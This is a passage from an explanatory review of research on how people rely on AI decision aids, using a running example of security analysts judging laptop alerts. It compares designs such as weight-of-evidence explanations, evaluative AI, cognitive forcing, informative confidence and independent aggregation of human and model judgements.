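People may also treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that the model is competent, without examining what the explanation contains. Ellen Langer and her colleagues studied this habit in a well-known photocopier experiment (*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, 1978). An experimenter asked people who were about to use the machine to let her go first.

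| Reason given | Agreed, 5 pages to copy | Agreed, 20 pages to copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. People apparently paid attention to the reason once it mattered to them.

The closest equivalent for classifiers is the benefit of random highlights on hotel reviews. Bansal found that explanations made people accept right and wrong predictions alike, which also suggests that they were not examining the content closely. But when other people guessed ages from photographs, neither random nor real saliency maps significantly changed how closely they followed the model. The fraud analysts also rated irrelevant explanations lower than real ones, so they must have read at least some of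 them. People seem to treat an explanation as a sign of competence mainly when they have little other evidence, as is the case for most people trying to spot a fake review.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to check a model's answer. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. To answer a question about a passage of text, for example, a person could read either the passage or a written argument about it. Such an explanation saves little effort, so people inclined to accept the model's answer unchecked have no new reason to check it.

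In one experiment, 340 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Solving the largest ones takes a lot of searching, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker.

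The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but made no noticeable difference in the easy or medium ones, although the researchers had predicted an improvement in the medium mazes. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow than a written list of directions, and it also fell when correct answers earned more money.

These results are the strongest evidence that explanations help people check the model, but the mazes were an unusually favourable task. Every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake, and a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct. A list of features doesn't let an analyst verify the answer this way. "Domain age, 40% of the score" looks the same whether the laptop is under attack or running a new invoicing macro.

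Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that effort alone can make overreliance a sensible choice. In their formula, a person accepts the model's answer when

P(model right) ≥ P(person right) − λ / (γ + β)

where λ is the cost of working out the answer, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose working on a case costs the equivalent of 2 minutes, and being right instead of wrong is worth 10. A person who would be right 90% of the time should then accept any model that is right at least 70% of the time. Her employer, who wants correct decisions, would call this overreliance.

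The same reasoning shows when an explanation is worth checking. If checking lets an analyst correct three quarters of the model's mistakes, it is worth the chance that the model is wrong × 0.75 × 10 minutes. That is 1.5 minutes for a model that is right 80% of the time, but only 9 seconds for one that is right 98% of the time. Stracuzzi and Speed similarly warn that complacency is a particular risk with highly reliable systems and under heavy workloads. In the laptop queue, where 91% of alerts are false, checking would be worth almost 7 minutes per alert, so analysts there have much more reason to check than most experimental participants do.

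Holstein and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 180 people classified distorted photographs. A bonus for solving a case independently reduced overreliance and improved performance when the researchers offered it only on cases where the model was unsure. When they offered it on every case, people sacrificed accuracy to earn it. Paying people to work alone will make them follow the model less, so the improvement in performance is better evidence than the drop in overreliance that they had been saving effort.

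This explanation fits the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues less well. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effect of the predictions. They also took about 4% longer when they had the model's predictions, so they were not using it to save time. They may already have been working as carefully as they could.

### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

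*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the model's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. If this is right, better attribution methods will not help much with the laptop alert.

Many of the experimental results are consistent with this claim. Explanations helped people with mazes and law-school questions, whose answers they can verify, but helped little when people had to predict reoffending or students' results.

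Guo and colleagues object that verifiability matters only to the extent that the explanation itself reveals the true answer. An explanation can also help by changing how a person uses her other information. Their example is a summary of the model's accuracy that is the same for every case. It can't verify any particular answer, but if it shows that the model is unreliable, people can give more weight to their own knowledge.

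In the laptop example, a note that the model did not have the domain's age would be an explanation of this kind. It would not show whether the alert was a real attack, but the analyst would know that her own lookup of the age was new evidence. Fok and Weld's rule would wrongly dismiss the note as useless.

Guo and colleagues have the stronger argument in theory, but there is less experimental evidence for the kind of help they describe. The best example so far is the small gain from highlighted features in the house-price experiment, where nobody could have verified a price from the table. Fok and Weld's claim therefore seems too strong as a general rule, though it is a good guide to which explanations have worked in tests so far.

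Part of the disagreement is about what counts as relying on a model well. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the model turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether following it was a sensible policy. The person who followed a wrong label on a pair of faces relied on the model badly by the first standard but well by the second. Most experiments use the first standard, so some reported overreliance may have been good judgement.

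### Nothing to add

Some explanations may fail because they contain nothing that people have not already used, as with the book and beer reviews. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in a medical example that used hospital records and X-rays. They compared how much LIME, SHAP, a similar past case and a similar case with the opposite prediction would each add to decisions inferred from radiologists' written reports. The X-rays and records could have improved those decisions considerably, but none of the explanations added much on its own. The decisions came from a rule applied to the reports, so the comparison measures the information in the explanations and does not show how doctors would use them.

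The main reply is that an explanation with no new information may still direct someone to information she has overlooked. For example, highlighting part of an X-ray adds nothing to the image, but it may draw a doctor's attention to a part she skipped. A lack of new information would also make an explanation useless rather than harmful, so it cannot explain why doctors did worse with written reasons than with saliency maps when the model was wrong.

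### Telling the causes apart

No single cause accounts for all of these results. The effort of checking best accounts for when explanations help, as they did with the hardest mazes. Misweighing best accounts for why radiologists gained nothing from an accurate model, since neither effort nor a lack of information would push their estimates in the wrong direction. The evidence for anchoring and the appearance of competence comes from narrower settings, and both could make misweighing worse.

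An observer can't tell from a decision alone which mistake an analyst has made, as in Stracuzzi and Speed's example of the doctor. To separate these mistakes, an experiment would ask analysts for a probability with and without the model's help, as Agarwal and colleagues did. It would use past alerts with known outcomes and could vary one thing at a time.

| What the researchers vary | Result that would point to a cause |
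|---|---|
| Whether the model had the domain's age | Misweighing, if analysts revise their estimates equally far in both cases |
| Whether the verdict comes before or after the analyst's own look | Anchoring, if final estimates differ although the information is the same |
| Whether the explanation is real or random | Appearance of competence, if both make analysts accept more alerts |
| How long the same explanation takes to check | Cost of checking, if analysts accept more false alerts when it takes longer |
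| Whether the facts in the explanation also appear beside the score | Nothing to add, if the explanation helps only when they do not |

Testing every combination would require 32 versions of the display, too many for most security teams. A company could start with the domain's age, because it can train a second version of its classifier without that input and run both versions on old alerts. It should keep only the alerts that get about the same score from both, and tell the analysts which version they are using. If analysts weigh the evidence correctly, finding out that a domain is new will raise their estimates more when the model did not have the domain's age than when it did.

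## Which designs help people combine the evidence better?

With a standard explanation, the analyst has to work out how much each finding should count and whether she has already counted it. Some designs reduce this work, and others change the order in which she does it. The best experimental results so far come from models whose confidence is high when they are right and low when they are wrong, and from procedures that keep a person's judgement separate from the model's. Weight of evidence, the design that best fits the double-counting problem, has had very little testing.

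### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight = log [P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false)]

Evidence with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and evidence with a negative weight counts against it. The statistician I. J. Good popularised the idea from 1950 onwards, and Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, built a method for explaining classifiers on it. Logarithms turn the multiplication in the odds form into addition:

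log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the weights

Suppose the laptop alert's likelihood ratio of 95 comes from two items with ratios of 19 and 5. With logarithms to base 10, the explanation would look like this:

| Item | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prior odds) | 1/999 | −3.00 |
| A word processor launched a script | 19 | +1.28 |
| The domain is less than 30 days old | 5 | +0.70 |
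| Total | 95/999 | −1.02 |

The total corresponds to the earlier probability of 8.7%. The analyst then looks up the domain's registry entry, which shows that the domain is three days old and that its owner used a registration company popular with attackers. She judges that an attack is ten times as likely as a harmless event to involve such an entry. Her finding includes everything in the model's second item, so she should remove that item before adding her own.

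| What she does | Posterior odds | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds her finding to the whole alert | 95 × 10 / 999 | 49% |
| Strikes out the model's second item first | 19 × 10 / 999 | 16% |

A feature attribution would not let her do this, because it contains no ratios to remove.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general version, in which the person multiplies each weight by a factor γ that reflects how much she thinks the item should count. In their example, dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion has a large weight, but the doctor knows that hair is irrelevant and sets γ to 0, which is the same as striking the item out. If the analyst's lookup overlapped only partly with the model's item, she would have to judge the overlap herself and might set γ to 0.5, which reduces the ratio of 5 to about 2.2 and gives a probability of 30%.

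Simple addition also assumes that the items are independent given the truth. If they are not, each item's weight must account for the items before it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a general formula that does this, but the probabilities it requires are hard to estimate, so they also offer a shortcut that treats the items as independent. Suppose new domains are 12 times as common in attacks as in harmless events overall, but only 5 times as common among events where a word processor launches a script. The shortcut would give a combined ratio of 19 × 12 = 228 instead of 19 × 5 = 95, and a probability of 19% instead of 8.7%. Developers can avoid some of these errors by giving related features a single weight.

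To explain a black box, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the model's predictions rather than from the true outcomes. The resulting ratio measures how much more common a feature is among events the model would flag than among events it would pass. This is a reasonable way to explain the model, but analysts need a different ratio for the odds form. A company that wants its analysts to add and strike out weights should estimate those weights from past events whose outcomes it knows.

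Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried their tool with ten machine-learning practitioners, who used it to answer questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Sessions lasted 1.7 hours on average, including a tutorial of about 40 minutes. Seven of the ten struggled with base rates in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They did better in the main study, perhaps because the display showed the base rates. Some participants confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

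These interviews examined how people read the explanations, but had no comparison group and did not measure decision accuracy. They suggest that a security team should let software do the addition and show the base rate on every alert, so that the analyst would only have to mark the items she has already counted.

### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Decision-support tools usually give an answer and then justify it, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls "recommend and defend". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed replacing this with "evaluative AI", which provides evidence for and against each hypothesis and leaves the conclusion to the person. Weight of evidence is one of several methods that could supply this evidence.

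The slides for Miller's talk *Explainable AI is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!* include a sketch of such an interface for skin lesions. The doctor chooses one of seven possible diagnoses, such as melanoma, and the screen sorts the patient's features into two columns, for and against. If she picks another diagnosis, the screen sorts them again.

Sorting evidence by hypothesis could help with the laptop because the evidence that raised an alert may not help the analyst choose between the explanations she is considering. A word processor that launches a script is 19 times as common in attacks as in harmless events generally. But if she is deciding between an attack and a new invoicing macro, the script launch doesn't help, because the macro also launches a script and the ratio is about 1. The new domain still matters if company macros seldom contact new domains. Sorting by hypothesis would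 show her this difference, which a single list of reasons for the alert would hide.

Experiments with this design have had mixed results. Le and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge from six features whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights but not the prediction. A third group, which had the evaluative design, saw the weights for all three prices and no prediction. The third group made the most accurate decisions. They accepted fewer wrong predictions than the first group but rejected slightly more right ones.

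Judging by their written reasons, participants with the evaluative design also relied more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge. That probably did little harm with house prices, but it would be a serious drawback for an analyst, because much of what she adds to the model's output is knowledge of her own company's systems.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Participants used 20 characteristics to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some worked alone, some saw a model's estimate, some saw evidence, and some saw both. The evaluative group had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their decisions were not significantly better, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

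The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, whereas Kornowicz made people ask for it. His evidence was SHAP contributions, which are not likelihood ratios, and it covered 20 characteristics instead of six. He had each person make only four decisions because Miller intended the design for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, but four decisions are a noisy measure of anyone's accuracy.

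Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, ran a larger test with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a theme was present among them, some with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who worked alone, those who got a recommendation, and those who explored evidence without a recommendation. People who explored the evidence took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

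The designs did differ in how much evidence people required before they said that a theme was present. To measure this, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart (d′) from her threshold for saying yes (c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that people accept, and F is the share of false themes they accept. The function Z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A lower c means people need less evidence to accept a theme.

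| Help from the model | Change in c compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and evidence to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

A change of 0.34 would matter to a security team. Suppose an analyst acts on 90% of the 95 real attacks and 32% of the 999 false alarms. If her threshold fell by 0.34 while her ability to tell attacks from false alarms stayed the same, she would act on 4 or 5 more attacks and about 130 more false alarms.

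The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", is not necessarily a mistake. Their participants were generally reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower threshold may have brought some of them closer to the best one. It would help the analyst if a missed attack did more harm than about 29 needless interruptions. The evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that experts are just as susceptible as novices, is weak because the participants were all lay people and the researchers inferred it from differences in how much they knew about the task.

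### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means arranging the task so that people have to think before they can accept the model's answer. Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Le and colleagues, the forms that researchers have proposed include the following:

- The person has to ask for the advice.
- The person answers first, then sees the advice and can change her answer.
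- The advice appears only after a 30-second wait.
- The person sees the explanation but never the advice.

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary advice accompanied by explanations, but Kornowicz notes that it did not improve overall performance. Users also tend to like such designs less. Le and colleagues list extra time and lower trust as the known drawbacks.

Overreliance can fall without any gain in accuracy because people who become more sceptical also reject some good advice. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and forcing leads people to reject 10 more of every 100 wrong answers and 5 more of every 100 right ones. In 100 cases, they gain 3 correct decisions from the model's 30 wrong answers and lose 3.5 from its 70 right ones. The veterinary radiologists who had to record an answer first showed the same general scepticism.

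The same change could help a security team, because most alerts are false. An analyst would act on 100 fewer false alarms and about 5 fewer real attacks. This is worthwhile if a missed attack is less than about 21 times as harmful as a needless interruption. However, she would get much the same result, without waiting, by raising her threshold for acting.

Hiding the advice but showing the explanation has produced conflicting results. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) in which this approach improved decisions and helped people learn. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, people who saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction did worse than those who saw evidence for all three prices. People who see evidence for only one answer can often guess the model's prediction, so hiding it may not make them consider the alternatives.

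An employer can also pay people to think for themselves instead of forcing them to. Holstein and colleagues assume that working on a case takes effort λ and that a person who does so is right with probability P. A bonus of λ/P for each case she solves correctly on her own then removes the incentive to accept the model's answer just to save effort. If a case takes 2 minutes and she is right 90% of the time, the bonus should be worth about 2.2 minutes of her time. The bonus worked only on cases where the model was unsure, so this approach needs a model whose confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong.

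### Confidence that separates right from wrong

A confidence figure can be calibrated but uninformative. If a model is right on 66% of cases and reports 66% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the figure which answers to reject. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore studied a second property, metacognitive sensitivity, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The measure is 0.5 when confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 when it separates them perfectly. The earlier division of the laptop alerts into "high" and "moderate" scores 0.79.

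To test the effect on people, Li and Steyvers showed 110 online participants three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, rated their confidence, saw a model's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of the 100 trials. Each person worked with one of five simulated models.

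| Model's accuracy | Separation of right from wrong | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice | Ideal user's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The first four models were equally accurate, but people's final accuracy with them ranged from 0.67 to 0.78. The fifth model was less accurate, but its confidence was very informative. People did as well with it as with the best of the first four, and significantly better than with the other three, whose confidence was less informative. A security team that chooses a classifier by accuracy alone could therefore buy the less useful one.

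The last column, which is not in the paper, applies Li and Steyvers' formula to a person who is right 55% of the time on her own and always follows whichever answer is more likely to be right. Real participants came close to this ideal, which is unusual in experiments with advice. The rule is simple enough to learn, because a person only has to find the confidence level above which the model is more accurate than she is.

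Analysts would have more trouble learning this rule. Participants got 100 rounds of immediate feedback, while an analyst may wait weeks to find out whether an alert was real. The researchers also set the models' accuracy and confidence artificially, so the models probably did not tend to fail on the same trials as people. A real classifier and an analyst working in the same domain may well be wrong on the same cases, and even very informative confidence does not prevent the analyst from counting their shared evidence twice.

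Improving a model's confidence scores is mainly the developers' job. They can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but this does not improve separation because the alerts stay in the same order. Li and Steyvers say that improving separation usually requires changing the model's design or training.

Whether people can use the model's probabilities also depends on the task. When Cohen and colleagues showed participants the probabilities for each answer to law-school questions, accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for the prediction alone. On their visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities were right 60.5% of the time. A simple rule using the same information would have been right 69.5% of the time. It accepted the model's answer when the gap between the two highest probabilities was large enough and otherwise kept the person's answer. The researchers calculated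 this afterwards from 20 people's answers, so the rule still needs a test on new participants.

### Separate judgements combined by a rule

The final design hides the model's output from the person until she has decided, then combines the two judgements by a fixed procedure. In Berger and colleagues' version, called a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and a model judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer decides.

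If all three make their mistakes independently, and each person is right with probability p and the model with probability q, the procedure's accuracy is

p × q + p × (1 − q) × p + (1 − p) × q × p

The terms cover the case where the first person and the model are both right, and the two cases where one of them is wrong and the second person corrects the error. If the model and both people are each right 80% of the time, the procedure is right 89.6% of the time.

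Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary advice using the ten datasets described earlier. They paired the recorded judgements of people who had worked without help and calculated what the procedure would have decided. The procedure was more accurate than people with the model's advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

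The advantage mostly remained when the advice came with explanations. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with various forms of explained advice, about equal in two and less accurate in three. For dermatologists, explanations did not improve accuracy beyond the advice alone, but the procedure raised it by 3 points. All three failures involved the fake hotel reviews, where the model was right 87% of the time and people alone were almost guessing, at 51.1%, so using them as tiebreakers discarded much of the information in the model's predictions.

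The procedure does better because independent tiebreakers are more willing than advised people to side with the model. When the model was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 34% for advised people. But when the model was wrong and the first person right, the tiebreaker rejected the model's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people. Across all cases, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the model was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Based on these figures, the procedure would be less accurate than advice if the model were right less than about 53% of the time. The models in these datasets were right 77% of the time.

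This is a problem for alert queues, where the model has labelled every alert an attack and is right only 8.7% of the time. A company could instead enter "harmless" as the model's judgement, since that is the more probable answer for a typical alert. The table shows how much this choice matters, assuming that each analyst acts on 90% of real attacks and 32% of false alarms and that the analysts' mistakes are independent.

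| Procedure | Alerts that need a second analyst | Attacks acted on | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst decides | 0 | 86 | 320 |
| Model's judgement entered as "attack" | 689 | 94 | 537 |
| Model's judgement entered as "harmless" | 405 | 77 | 102 |

The company disconnects a laptop if either analyst thinks it is under attack (second row) or only if both do (third row). Neither version uses any further information from the model, because every alert gets the same judgement. The procedure would make better use of the model if "high" and "moderate" alerts got different judgements, or if analysts also reviewed some events that raised no alert.

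The main objection to combining judgements by rule is that a rule cannot use evidence that nobody has encoded. Suppose the first analyst phones the IT department, learns that the script belongs to its new macro, and answers "harmless". The model's judgement is "attack", and the second analyst, who doesn't know about the call, also answers "attack". The rule counts the first analyst's nearly conclusive evidence as one vote, so the company disconnects the laptop.

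The first analyst could record the call, but not her verdict, in the case file for the second analyst to read. Their judgements would no longer be fully independent, which would reduce the benefit of having two analysts, but that is better than ignoring the best evidence in the case. An analyst with decisive evidence also needs a way to overrule the procedure. These exceptions would have to be rare, or the company would be back to one person weighing the model's output by intuition.

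The results also come from a re-analysis of existing decisions, so nobody worked under this procedure. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the model had disagreed, which might make her more careful or slower. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to the most skilled people, who would see only the disputed cases. Many security teams could do this through their existing system for escalating alerts.

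### What the designs cost an analyst

None of these experiments used security professionals. The table compares what each design requires and who took part in the studies described here.

| Design | What the analyst has to do | Cost in time | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | Mark the items she has already counted | Training of about 40 minutes, plus reading time | 10 machine-learning practitioners; lay people in the house-price test |
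| Evaluative AI | Compare the evidence for each hypothesis | About 20 seconds more per decision than a bare recommendation in one experiment | Lay people |
| Cognitive forcing | Answer first, ask for the advice or wait for it | 30 seconds per case if she has to wait | Includes 19 veterinary radiologists who answered first |
| Informative confidence | Compare one number with her own certainty | A few seconds | 110 lay people |
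| Independent aggregation | Judge the case without the model's answer | A second person for 22% to 49% of cases | Lay people and doctors, from past studies |

In most of these experiments, participants had little or no evidence beyond what was on the screen. They could not phone anyone or look up a domain. We can therefore learn more from the results about how people use a model's evidence than about how they combine it with their own.

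Because the designs take different amounts of time, they may suit different stages. Twenty extra seconds on each of 1,094 alerts adds up to about six hours, and a 30-second wait on each adds up to about nine. Miller concedes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. Informative confidence takes the analyst almost no extra time, so it suits the first pass through the queue.

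The slower designs are more practical for the few alerts that need a full investigation. The Sandia analysts promoted only 17 of 2,834 alerts to that stage, and 20 extra seconds on each would have added less than six minutes in total. A list of weights with items to strike out would also be most useful at that stage, because analysts are most likely to have gathered their own evidence by then.
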